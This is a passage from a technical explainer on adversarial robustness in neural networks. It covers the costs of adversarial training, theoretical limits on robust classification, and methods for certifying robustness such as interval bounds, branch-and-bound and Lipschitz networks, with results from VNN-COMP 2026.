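A model can lose all the benefit of adversarial training when an attack makes a different type of change from those it was trained on. Zimmerli and colleagues found that adversarial fine-tuning, a further round of training on attacked images, helped image networks cope with structural variations but not with changes in colour. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, training models against a weaker attack that inserts random tokens never brought GCG's success rate below the 10% target, whatever the models' size.

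Networks also remain unreliable on images that look nothing like their training data. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) started from random noise and adjusted it until a network was more than 90% confident that it showed a particular class, such as a cat. They then measured how many independent directions these images varied in. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, while real photographs of one class varied in about ten. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones confidently assigned a narrower range of images to a class, but even the most robust network's range was far wider than a person's would be. This correlation does not establish that narrowing the range would make a network robust.

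### The cost in computation and accuracy

Every step of the attack requires another pass through the network. Bartoldson and colleagues calculate that the usual ten-step attack makes a training step take nine times as much computation as an ordinary one, not counting the larger networks and datasets that robustness seems to need. Faster methods exist, but the three RobustBench entries marked as focusing on fast adversarial training reach only 43% to 45% robust accuracy. Some of them use small networks, so the attack is not the only reason for the low scores.

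The loss of clean accuracy is harder to measure, because developers seldom report how an ordinary version of their network performs. Mądry and colleagues reported both figures for their CIFAR-10 network, which reached 95.2% with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 adversarially trained networks from RobustBench with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the adversarially trained networks were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate. The gap on CIFAR-100 was 17.5 points, or 14.0 among the networks whose design Bunzel could match exactly.

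Bunzel also reports a 12-point gap on CIFAR-10 relative to the best ordinary classifier of any kind. That gap matters to someone choosing a product, but it overstates the accuracy lost to adversarial training, since the best classifier also has a different design and may have had more data. The loss has also shrunk. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks trail the best ordinary classifier by about six points, and MixedNUTS, which combines a robust network with an ordinary one, reaches 95.19% clean and 69.71% robust accuracy. Part of the early loss therefore came from the training methods of the time, even if some loss may be unavoidable in theory.

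## Limits set by geometry, data and computation

Part of the difficulty may lie in the task itself, so better training methods may close only some of the gap that adversarial training leaves. Since 2018, researchers have proved several theorems that support this view, some covering every possible classifier and others every training method. All of the theorems rest on assumptions, and it is often unclear whether photographs meet them.

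### Why a few mistakes lie close to most inputs

Suppose that each of an input's n numbers follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution around zero with standard deviation σ, independently of the others. Suppose also that a classifier gives the wrong answer on a share μ of these inputs, with μ below one half. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem from the 1970s, then limits how far the inputs can be from the mistakes. In the form that Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) use in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, at least half of all inputs have a mistake within an ℓ2 distance of

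−σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For an error rate of 1%, this distance is 2.33σ. A typical input with 3,072 numbers has a length of about 55σ, so an attacker can turn at least half of the inputs into mistakes by moving them about 4% of their length. The fuller version of the inequality in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) implies that twice the distance, 4.65σ, is enough for 99% of inputs.

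If inputs are normally distributed with standard deviation σ in every direction, a classifier's mistakes are farthest from other inputs when they all lie on one side of a flat boundary. A boundary that cuts off 1% of inputs is 2.33σ from the centre, however many dimensions there are, and a region of any other shape brings the mistakes at least as close to the typical input. Inputs get longer with each added dimension, so this distance shrinks relative to their length. This is an example of concentration of measure, which means that in high dimensions nearly all the probability lies close to any set that isn't extremely small. It also affects data made of bits. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019) cites a proof that an attacker who can change on the order of √n of an input's n bits can raise the error rate from 1% to 50%.

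Under these assumptions, a classifier can raise the limit on median distance only by making fewer mistakes, and the limit rises slowly as the error rate falls. Doubling it from 2.33σ to 4.65σ requires cutting the error rate from 1% to about 1 in 600,000.

Noisy copies of a photograph follow a Gaussian distribution if the noise is Gaussian, although photographs themselves do not. Ford and colleagues therefore made many noisy copies of each test image and used PGD to estimate how far each copy was from the nearest mistake. For all five CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks they tested, the distances were close to the largest that the inequality allows. Attackers can therefore find mistakes near noisy images because the networks already misclassify some noisy images. The theorem doesn't cover the original clean photograph. For that, Ford and colleagues had to assume that the boundary between correct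 and incorrect classifications is nearly flat, which predicted the measured distances well for most images. The prediction was least accurate for the adversarially trained network, whose mistakes were further away than a flat boundary would imply.

### A task that networks almost solve

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) studies an artificial task whose geometry is known exactly. Each input is a point on one of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to identify which sphere the point is on. The paper proves that if a classifier misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n, where n is the number of dimensions. For an error rate of 1%, this bound is roughly 0.1.

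A network trained on 50 million points made no mistakes on 20 million random test points, yet a version of PGD that stayed on the sphere found mistakes at an average distance of only 0.18 from its starting points. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on the inner sphere were 1.25 apart.

The theorem does not apply to a classifier that makes no mistakes, and such a classifier exists for this task. Gilmer and colleagues trained a simpler network, whose output is a weighted sum of squares, and it learned the task perfectly with unlimited data. When trained on a million examples, it still passed a test on 20 million random points, but 325 of its 500 coefficients were outside the range that a perfect solution requires. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a different method that gives a near-perfect classifier for the spheres from a modest amount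 of data. The obstacle on this dataset is therefore eliminating the last tiny fraction of errors, which random testing is very unlikely to reveal.

### Whether images are spread out enough

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, do not assume any particular error rate. They treat an image as a point in a cube, with each of its n numbers between 0 and 1, and assume that the images in a class are not packed too tightly. Let U be the highest density of the class, where 1 is the density of images spread evenly over the whole cube. If the classifier assigns at most half of the cube to this class, then a random image from the class is either misclassified or within an ℓ2 distance ε of an image with another label, with a probability of at least

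1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε)

For an evenly spread class and ε = 1, this is 99.97%, even though the cube's diagonal is about 55 for n = 3,072. This again follows from concentration of measure. The other labels together cover at least half of the cube, and nearly every point in the cube is close to any set that large.

The result depends heavily on U, and real images are far from evenly spread, since neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values. If a class used only half the range of each number, U would be at least 2^3072. The formula would then give a negative number, which guarantees nothing, for every ε below about 18. That threshold is roughly ten times the ℓ2 distance that the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows. The formula also applies to ℓ∞ distances, but at 8/255 it is negative even for an evenly spread class. Shafahi and colleagues give a tighter version that helps when a class takes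 up very little of the cube.

Shafahi and colleagues also tested whether having more dimensions makes classifiers easier to fool. They enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels, which adds dimensions without adding information. They proved that the change needed to fool the best possible classifier then grows in exact proportion to the image's ℓ2 norm. Ordinary networks did become easier to fool on the enlarged digits, so this weakness must come from their training. CIFAR-10 classifiers were far more vulnerable than classifiers of enlarged digits with about the same number of dimensions (3,072 for CIFAR-10 and 3,136 for the digits), with or without adversarial training. The researchers attribute this at least partly to the greater variety of images within each CIFAR-10 class.

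Gilmer and colleagues showed that geometry alone does not force a network's mistakes on MNIST to be as close to the digits as they are. They constructed a set that contains 1% of the digits but lies at an average distance of 6.59 from them. The mistakes of an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% were at an average distance of only 1.3. The constructed set shows only what geometry allows, since no trained model makes its mistakes there.

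*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) formalizes this reply by proving that a robust classifier can exist only if the data distribution concentrates a large share of its probability in regions of small volume. Photographs probably meet this condition, since a random array of pixels almost never looks like one. But the condition is necessary, not sufficient. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* considers images that a generative model produces from Gaussian random numbers. If small changes to those numbers make only small changes to the image, the Gaussian limit also applies to the images, however little of the cube they fill. Nobody knows the true distribution of photographs well enough to say which description fits better.

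### When accuracy depends on fragile evidence

Clean accuracy and robustness can conflict even with unlimited data. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves this for an artificial task with labels +1 and −1. One feature of each input equals the correct label with probability p, say 95%, and has the opposite sign otherwise. There are also d weak features, each equal to the label times a small number η, plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single weak feature is almost useless, but the average of all d gives the right label more than 99% of the time if η is at least 3/√d. The attacker may change every feature by 2η. With 3,072 weak features and η = 3/√d, this change is about 0.11, or a ninth of the noise's standard deviation.

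Any classifier with a clean accuracy of 1 − δ then has a robust accuracy of at most

pδ / (1 − p)

With p = 95% and δ = 1%, the limit is 19%.

The attacker can shift each weak feature's average from η to −η, so that together the weak features look exactly like those of the other label. The strong feature is too large to flip. It is misleading on 5% of clean inputs, and a classifier that is 99% accurate can get at most a fifth of these wrong. On the rest, it must follow the weak features rather than the strong one. After the attack, the 95% of inputs whose strong feature is correct look just like clean inputs of the other label with a misleading strong feature. The classifier follows the weak features on at least four fifths of these and gets them wrong, so it is right on at most a fifth of 95%, or 19% of all inputs. If some of its errors were on clean inputs whose strong feature is correct,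 the limit would be lower.

A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% accuracy with or without the attack. In this task, any accuracy above 95% on unattacked inputs comes entirely from evidence that an attacker can reverse.

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that the altered inputs are not proper adversarial examples under its definition. In its two-feature version of the task, if an input's strong feature was already misleading, both features point to the other label after the attack, and it is hard to say why the original label should still count as correct. The objection has some force because the attack changes which label is most likely given the evidence. The same question arises with the attacked CIFAR-10 images that no longer clearly show the original object.

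In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) directly measured how close real classes are. For each image in four datasets, they computed the ℓ∞ distance to the nearest training image with a different label. The smallest distance between two CIFAR-10 training images from different classes was 0.212, or about 54 steps out of 255, so moving each image by eight steps cannot make them identical.

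Yang and colleagues then proved that an accurate and robust classifier exists whenever images of different classes are at least 2r apart. Their classifier picks the class nearest to the input. An image starts at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other. If an attacker moves it by less than r, it is still less than r from its own class and more than r from the others, so the label cannot change. For CIFAR-10, r is half the measured gap, or about 27/255, which is more than three times the perturbation usually allowed.

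This theorem is consistent with the 19% limit because the Gaussian features in the artificial task can take any value under either label, so its classes have no gap between them. But building Yang and colleagues' classifier requires knowing every image that could belong to each class, and a developer has only a sample. A new picture of a cat may be closer to some training picture of a dog than to any training picture of a cat, even if no two classes touch. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that they measured the gap on samples, and that a few images in other datasets were duplicates with different labels. Their result makes it unlikely that overlapping classes explain the loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10, but it does not show how to learn the robust classifier.

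### How much data robustness takes

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) asked how many training examples a learner needs to find a robust classifier when one exists. In their main model, the inputs of one class scatter around a centre θ and those of the other around −θ. The d coordinates of θ have an average size of about 1, and the Gaussian noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation of at most a constant times d^(1/4).

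One labelled example is enough for 99% clean accuracy. The learner multiplies the example by its label (+1 or −1) and uses the result as the weights of a linear classifier. Each weight is very inaccurate, because for d = 3,072 the noise can be several times larger than the signal. But a clean input's score is the sum of thousands of terms, and their errors mostly cancel.

An attacker prevents this cancellation, as with the linear cat-and-dog classifier, and can shift the score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, which here are mostly noise. Averaging n examples shrinks the noise in each weight by a factor of √n, and robust accuracy reaches 99% once n is about ε²√d, up to a constant. For a fixed ε, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to √d, which is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image.

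Schmidt and colleagues also proved that no learning method can do much better. With fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples, any method's expected robust error is close to 50%, no better than always giving the same answer. With so few examples, a learner's best estimate of each coordinate of the centre is smaller than ε, so an attacker can cancel it with one fixed change for each class.

For some data, robustness requires no extra training examples. In a second model, every input number is either +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, but a classifier that first rounds each number to +1 or −1 needs no more than for clean accuracy. Rounding removes any change smaller than 1, so the robustness does not come from gradient masking. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, and Schmidt and colleagues found that adding such a rounding step gave almost the best robustness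 then known at a perturbation budget of 0.1.

Colour photographs have no such shortcut. On CIFAR-10, the researchers' adversarially trained network classified almost all the training images correctly even under attack, but only 47% of attacked test images. Training on hundreds of millions of generated images later improved robustness, which is consistent with the original 50,000 being too few. However, the √d figure comes from a much simpler model and doesn't predict how many images would be enough.

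### How large the network must be

A robust network's output should change slowly as its input changes. Its Lipschitz constant is the fastest rate of change anywhere, measured per unit of ℓ2 distance. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a network with p parameters that fits n training examples with d numbers each must have a Lipschitz constant of at least roughly

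√(nd / p)

A model with about n parameters, just enough to fit n training examples of dimension d, has a Lipschitz constant of at least about √d. Keeping the constant at a moderate value that doesn't grow with d takes about nd parameters. For CIFAR-10, that is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 1.5 × 10⁸.

The theorem assumes that the inputs are concentrated like Gaussian data (or are a mixture of such groups), that the labels are partly random, that the parameters are not enormous, and that the network fits the training labels more closely than their randomness should allow. On concentrated data, the output of a smooth function hardly varies from one random input to the next, so the chance that a given function with Lipschitz constant L fits n partly random labels is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A network with p parameters can represent roughly e^p noticeably different functions. For one of them to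 fit, p must be at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the formula above.

Bubeck and Sellke describe their application of the law to real images as highly speculative. One problem is that photographs vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixels. They cite an estimate of about 40 such dimensions for ImageNet. If CIFAR-10 were similar, a robust model of it would need only about two million parameters, fewer than the smallest network in the 2024 scaling study, and the law might not constrain current networks. Bubeck and Sellke use larger values for the number of dimensions, because tightly packed data behave as if they had more, and they estimate that robust ImageNet models need at least 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters.

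The law also does not apply when training stops before the network fits the randomness in the labels. Bubeck and Sellke cite the early-stopping experiments of Rice and colleagues as support. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the assumption of concentrated data and finds that about n parameters may then be enough. Even where the law holds, size is necessary but not sufficient. A large network's output can still change abruptly, as the ordinary networks with 0% robust accuracy show.

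### When a robust classifier is too hard to find

Even if a robust classifier exists and the data are sufficient to identify it, finding it could take too long. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) credits Bubeck and colleagues with describing tasks in which robust training takes more computation than ordinary training. In the extreme case, a robust classifier exists but no efficient algorithm can learn it. Theorists can construct such tasks, but there is no evidence that recognising objects in photographs is one of them.

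Attackers also face a hard problem in principle. In the University of Bologna thesis *Asymmetries in Adversarial Settings*, Marro (2022) proved that deciding whether any permitted image fools a given network is NP-complete. Solutions to such problems are quick to check (here, by running the network on the image), but no known method finds them quickly in every case. The same difficulty makes exact proofs of robustness slow.

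A defender has to find parameters for which no permitted change to the input alters the label. Marro proved that this problem is complete for the complexity class Σ₂ᴾ, and most theorists believe that makes it strictly harder than the attacker's problem of finding a change that does. An attacker can check a proposed change by running the network once, but a defender checking proposed parameters has to solve the attacker's whole problem.

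Such results concern the hardest cases, and attacks on real networks are usually much easier. Marro computed the exact smallest successful change for about 2,200 images on six small networks and compared it with the changes found by seven standard attacks. On average, the attacks' changes were only 2% to 5% larger than the smallest. The theoretical hardness of attacking therefore gives networks of this size little protection. Computing the exact smallest change isn't feasible for large networks, so it is unknown whether attacks come as close there.

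Marro also designed a defence that reverses the imbalance. It attacks each incoming image and flags it if a small change alters the label. With exact attacks, running this defence is NP-complete and fooling it is Σ₂ᴾ-complete. In practice, it has to use ordinary attacks, which are fast enough but don't provide the guarantee.

### Why detection is not an easy way out

In 2022 Tramèr proved that detecting adversarial inputs is nearly as hard as labelling them correctly, if computing time is ignored. Suppose a classifier with a detector works at a budget of ε, meaning that it accepts and correctly labels a clean image, and either rejects or correctly labels every image within ε of it. Then there is a classifier without a detector that is just as accurate at a budget of ε/2.

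The new classifier takes an input that an attacker may have moved by up to ε/2 and searches everything within ε/2 of it for an image that the detector accepts. The search always succeeds because the clean original is within that distance. The image it finds is at most ε from the original, so its label must be correct, and the new classifier returns that label.

This gives a way to check claims about detectors. If someone reported 80% robust accuracy for a detector at 16/255 on CIFAR-10, that would imply a classifier with 80% robust accuracy at 8/255. The leaderboard's best is 73.71%, so either the detector is a breakthrough or the evaluation is too weak. However, the implied classifier relies on a search that could take an impractical amount of time, so a fast detector could still exist where no fast robust classifier does. Gilmer and colleagues give another reason for pessimism about detection.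 On their sphere dataset, most mistakes are a small step away from a correctly classified point, and an adversarial example has no distinguishing feature that would reveal tampering.

### What human vision suggests

People recognise objects accurately and don't notice when pixel values change by a few steps out of 255. Researchers therefore often take human vision as proof that a classifier can be both accurate and robust. If they are right, at least some of the assumptions behind these limits must be false for photographs. This is probably the best reason to doubt that the limits apply in practice, though the evidence is informal.

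Tsipras and colleagues point out that people score lower than machine learning models on some benchmarks. The models may get their extra accuracy from fragile features that people ignore. If so, the trade-off between accuracy and robustness applies to people too, and they have given up some accuracy for robustness.

Small changes can affect people too. Most of the human raters in the 2024 scaling study shared the network's wrong answer on some attacked images, although they may not have been fooled where the change had altered what the image shows. Researchers have never tested human vision with the gradient-based attacks that broke so many defences, because they cannot compute the gradient of a person's visual system. An attack on a person has to rely on trial and error or use changes that work on a model.

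## Proving robustness by tracking bounds through the network

These limits don't rule out proving that a particular network is robust on a particular image. The simple sum that certified the linear cat-and-dog classifier doesn't work for deep networks, but a verifier (a program that searches for proofs of robustness) can calculate, layer by layer, a range that must contain each intermediate value. If the final range allows only one label, the verifier has found a certificate.

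*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) calls a verifier sound if it never certifies an image that has an adversarial example within the budget. A complete verifier also finds an adversarial example whenever it does not certify an image, while an incomplete one may do neither.

### Interval bounds

Consider a network with two inputs and two hidden neurons:

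h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

y = h₁ − h₂ + 1.5

ReLU, the most common nonlinear step in image networks, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. A positive output y means "cat" and a negative one means "dog". At the input (1, 0), y is 1.5, so the label is "cat". If an attacker can change each input by up to 0.5, x₁ lies in [0.5, 1.5] and x₂ in [−0.5, 0.5].

Interval bound propagation computes a lower and an upper bound for every neuron. Here x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ both lie in [0, 2]. ReLU changes neither range, so h₁ and h₂ also lie in [0, 2]. The lower bound on y combines h₁ = 0 with h₂ = 2, and the upper bound combines h₁ = 2 with h₂ = 0, so the computed range is [−0.5, 3.5]. Since this range includes negative numbers, the method cannot certify the label.

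Yet no permitted input makes y negative. Within the budget, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ are never negative, so both ReLUs leave their inputs unchanged. That makes y equal to (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) + 1.5, or 2x₂ + 1.5, which has a true range of [0.5, 2.5]. The interval calculation is too pessimistic because it lets h₁ and h₂ vary independently, although they depend on the same inputs. Its lower bound combines h₁ = 0, which requires x₁ = 0.5, with h₂ = 2, which requires x₁ = 1.5.

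In a larger network, this error can grow with every layer. The advantage of intervals is that computing them takes only about as much work as running the network twice.

### Linear relaxation

Linear relaxation bounds each neuron with a formula in the inputs instead of a fixed number. In the example, the formulas are h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₁ − x₂. When the verifier substitutes them into y, x₁ cancels and the lower bound becomes 0.5, which proves that the label doesn't change.

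The calculation is harder when a ReLU is undecided, meaning its input could be negative or positive. Suppose the attacker's budget rises to 0.7. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ now range from −0.4 to 2.4, so both ReLUs are undecided. The true minimum of y is 0.1, so the label is still safe, but the verifier can no longer replace each ReLU with a single exact formula.

It uses two straight lines instead, one below the ReLU and one above it. If the ReLU's input z ranges from l (negative) to u (positive), then

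αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

for any slope α between 0 and 1. To find the lowest y, the verifier needs the lower line for h₁ and the upper line for h₂. The upper line gives h₂ ≤ (6/7)(x₁ − x₂ + 0.4). The best slope for the lower line turns out to be 6/7 as well, because x₁ then cancels and leaves

y ≥ (12/7)x₂ + 1.157

At x₂ = −0.7 this bound is −0.043, which is much tighter than the interval bound of −0.9 but still does not prove the label.

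### The convex relaxation barrier

No other choice of lines would help. The graph of an undecided ReLU is a bent line, and the smallest convex region (one without dents) that contains it is a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). At the permitted input x₁ = 0.7, x₂ = −0.7, h₁ is 0 and h₂ is 1.4, so y is 0.1. But the triangle for h₂ also allows 1.543, which would make y −0.043. Any method that encloses each ReLU separately in a convex region has to allow this false value.

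Salman and colleagues described this limit in 2019 and called it the convex relaxation barrier. It applies even if the verifier has unlimited time to find the best lines. A verifier can get past it only by considering several neurons together or by dividing the problem into cases.

### Branch-and-bound

Branch-and-bound divides the problem at an undecided ReLU. In the example, the verifier can split on the sign of x₁ − x₂:

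- If x₁ − x₂ is at least 0, then h₂ equals x₁ − x₂ exactly. Since h₁ is never less than x₁ + x₂, y is at least 2x₂ + 1.5, which is at least 0.1.
- If x₁ − x₂ is negative, then h₂ is 0 and y is at least 1.5.

Both cases give "cat", so one split completes the proof. Splitting on h₁ first would have left the lower bound at −0.043 in the case x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, so the verifier would have needed another split. Much of the engineering in modern verifiers therefore goes into choosing which neuron to split.

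Each split can double the number of cases, so a network with 50 undecided ReLUs could require checking about 10^15 cases. Good bounds avoid most of this work by settling many cases at once. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best tools combine branch-and-bound with linear bounds computed on graphics processors. The winner, α,β-CROWN, also adjusts the slopes of the lower lines automatically and adds constraints that link several neurons.

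### Why exact verification is NP-complete

No known method avoids exponential growth in every case. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, and Marro's theorem is a similar result about attacks. The 2017 proof converts instances of 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, into networks. In 3-SAT, the task is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause in a list, such as "A or B or not C", is true.

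A network with a single hidden layer can encode the puzzle. Each input is a number between 0 and 1 that represents one variable, with 1 meaning true and 0 meaning false. For the clause above, one neuron computes ReLU(1 − A − B − (1 − C)), which is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. Inputs such as 0.5 are not truth values, so two more neurons per variable compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1), which is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The puzzle has a solution exactly when some input makes all these quantities zero. A verifier that quickly gave exact answers for every network would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

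Ladner and colleagues include 100 networks of this type in their tests, half of them from puzzles with a solution and half from puzzles without one. The organisers know the right answers in advance, so they can also use these networks to find errors in the verifiers.

### Training networks to be verifiable

The difficulty of a proof depends on how a network computes its output as well as on how robust it is. Within the original budget of 0.5, the example network gives the same output as the simpler network y = ReLU(2x₂ + 1.5). Intervals give the exact range for the simpler network but fail on the original. The competition also included Relusplitter, a tool that makes proofs harder by rewriting a network so that more of its ReLUs are undecided. The network's output stays the same, so it is no less robust.

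Certified training makes a network easier to verify. It uses the ranges of the network's outputs to compute an upper bound on the worst-case loss, then adjusts the parameters to reduce that bound. Adversarial training instead reduces a lower bound on the worst-case loss.

De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, notes that intervals work better for this purpose than tighter methods do, because the tighter bounds change less smoothly as the parameters change and are therefore harder to optimise. But a network trained only on interval bounds has poor clean accuracy. Presumably part of the reason is that the training penalises useful computations in which neurons cancel each other, as h₁ and h₂ do in the example. The best recent methods therefore mix the two losses:

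loss = (1 − α) · (loss on the attacked image) + α · (upper bound on the loss)

Here α sets the balance between adversarial training (α = 0) and certified training (α = 1). After training, developers use branch-and-bound to certify images for which the interval bounds are too loose.

De Palma compared adversarial and certified training on CIFAR-10 in the same seven-layer design. The certified networks also learned to imitate the internal features of the adversarially trained ones, which raised their average clean accuracy at a perturbation radius of 8/255 from 54.1% to 55.2%. The verifier had up to ten minutes per image, and the certified accuracy figures cover only the first 500 test images.

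| Budget | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | adversarial | 88.23% | 73.26% | 1.2% |
| 2/255 | certified | 81.55% | 70.71% | 64.4% |
| 8/255 | adversarial | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0.0% |
| 8/255 | certified | 55.13% | 36.80% | 35.8% |

At 8/255, the certified network's clean accuracy was 23 percentage points lower than the adversarially trained network's, and its accuracy under attack was about five points lower. However, its true robust accuracy is known to be close to 36%, whereas that of the adversarially trained network could be anywhere from 0% to about 42%. At 2/255, the difference in clean accuracy was only about seven points.

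Larger networks do not necessarily get better certificates. Ladner and colleagues report that, for perturbations of up to 2/255, a wider version of a network had higher clean accuracy than the original (85.4% compared with 83.5%) but lower certified accuracy (60.3% compared with 66.0%). The verifier ran out of time on 14% of the test images for the wider network, even with more than 16 minutes for each, so the network's true robust accuracy is between 60% and 75%. Its certified accuracy may therefore be lower because its robustness is harder to prove, rather than because it is less robust.

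### Networks with a bounded rate of change

Another approach limits how fast the network's output can change at all. If a network has a Lipschitz constant of L in ℓ2 distance, then moving the input by a distance r moves its list of scores by at most Lr. The gap between two scores can shrink by at most √2 times as much. Delattre and Cao (2025), in *Robust Certificates for Neural Networks*, therefore give a certified distance of at least

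margin / (√2 · L)

where the margin is the gap between the correct label's score and the next highest score. With L = 1 and a margin of 1, the certificate covers every change smaller than about 0.71. The verifier only has to run the network once and subtract two scores.

A useful value of L is hard to find. Multiplying the layers' separate limits usually gives far too large a value, as it did for AlexNet. Delattre and Cao give the example of a 110-layer linear network whose true constant is about 235, while the product of its layers' limits is about 10^10. Designers solve this by building layers that cannot magnify a change. One way is to divide a layer's weights by its largest singular value, which is the most the layer can stretch any input. Each layer's limit is then 1, so the product is also 1.

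These constraints rule out many standard designs and make the networks hard to scale up, but the networks work well for large ℓ∞ budgets. SortNet, a design from *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022), gets its ℓ∞ certificates directly from the margin. De Palma calls it the best-performing network of this type and suspects that ordinary ReLU networks have fundamental limitations at a budget of 8/255.

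It is unclear whether certification has to reduce accuracy so much. Mangal and colleagues argue that it doesn't, at least in theory. They extend Yang and colleagues' result about well-separated classes to show that a classifier can be accurate, robust and easy to certify, but the result does not show how to train one.

### Comparing the certified and empirical records

The highest published certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 appears to be 41.78%, which *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) achieved by training SortNet with additional generated images. The best empirical accuracy on RobustBench is 73.71%, about 32 percentage points higher.

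The two figures belong to different networks, so the difference between them does not mean that 32% of images have undiscovered adversarial examples. The empirical record holder is much larger than SortNet and has a clean accuracy of 93.68%, compared with about 55% for SortNet. Measuring how far attacks overestimate robustness would require both figures to come from the same network, as they do in De Palma's comparison.

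The gap is how much measured performance a developer currently has to give up to get a proof. The model with the highest measured robust accuracy has no such proof, so its true robust accuracy could in principle be lower than SortNet's, but only if there is an attack far stronger than any now known.

Generated data has not closed the gap either. It raised SortNet's certified accuracy by 1.39 points, much less than adversarially trained networks have gained from additional images.

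### How large a network verifiers can handle

VNN-COMP is the main public test of verifiers. In 2026, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. This success rate depends on the choice of problems, because benchmark designers filter out some easy cases and set time limits to fit the competition. A deliberately simple tool that runs PGD and then tries linear bounds, without branch-and-bound, solved 1,551.

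The largest network in the competition was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Its 18 problems allow changes to anywhere from a single pixel to all 150,528 input numbers, so a proof for this network may cover a very small set of images. Parameter counts are a poor guide to difficulty because problems also differ in how many inputs can vary. The image generators had up to 68 million parameters, but only five of their inputs could vary. The CIFAR-100 classifiers had 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, and all 3,072 of their inputs could vary.

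Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are harder to verify because, besides ReLUs, they contain attention layers, which multiply values computed from different parts of the input. The competition's two transformers for CIFAR-10 had only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, and their designers reduced the number of layers and replaced one standard component to make verification feasible. The problems used a budget of just 1/255. A language model with 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, is more than 90,000 times as large as either of them.

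The competition includes a text benchmark, safeNLP, with sentences from medical queries and from questions about whether a chatbot is human. However, a separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and the verifier checks only the 4,000-parameter classifier that takes this list as input. The proof covers a box of such lists, but not the language model or every possible rewording of the sentence.

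*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tried to certify the next token predicted by GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. At a radius of 0.002, its method certified 40% of 50 samples. These results are not strict proofs, because the method relies on a safety factor that the researchers raised from 1.5 to 2 after finding false certificates in testing. The results also cover only tiny numerical changes and a single predicted token, whereas an attacker can rewrite the text and a model's reply may run to thousands of tokens.

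Lipschitz bounds do not easily avoid this problem. Delattre and Cao explain that standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant, because the scores that determine how much each token attends to the others grow with the square of the input. Modified versions have finite bounds, but these grow with the length of the text and become useless at several thousand tokens. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, also consider interval and linear methods infeasible for complex designs or high-dimensional data because they need too much time and memory.

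### When the program does not match the proof

Most verifiers analyze a network as if it computed with exact real numbers, but computers store numbers with limited precision and round after almost every operation. A guarantee proved for the mathematical network can therefore fail for the program that runs.

Suppose a developer artificially changes the example network by inserting one step that adds 100 million to y and another that subtracts it again. In exact arithmetic, nothing changes, and y is still at least 0.5 for every input within the original budget. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, however, representable numbers near 100 million are 8 apart, so adding 100 million to any y between 0.5 and 2.5 gives exactly 100 million after rounding. The subtraction then always gives 0 instead of a positive number, so the program no longer outputs "cat", even though the proof is valid for exact arithmetic.

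Rounding errors in ordinary networks are much smaller and matter mainly when the proven margin is close to zero, but an attacker can look for inputs with such small margins. The network's output can also depend on the hardware and the order in which the program adds numbers, so a proof would have to cover the exact version the developer deploys.

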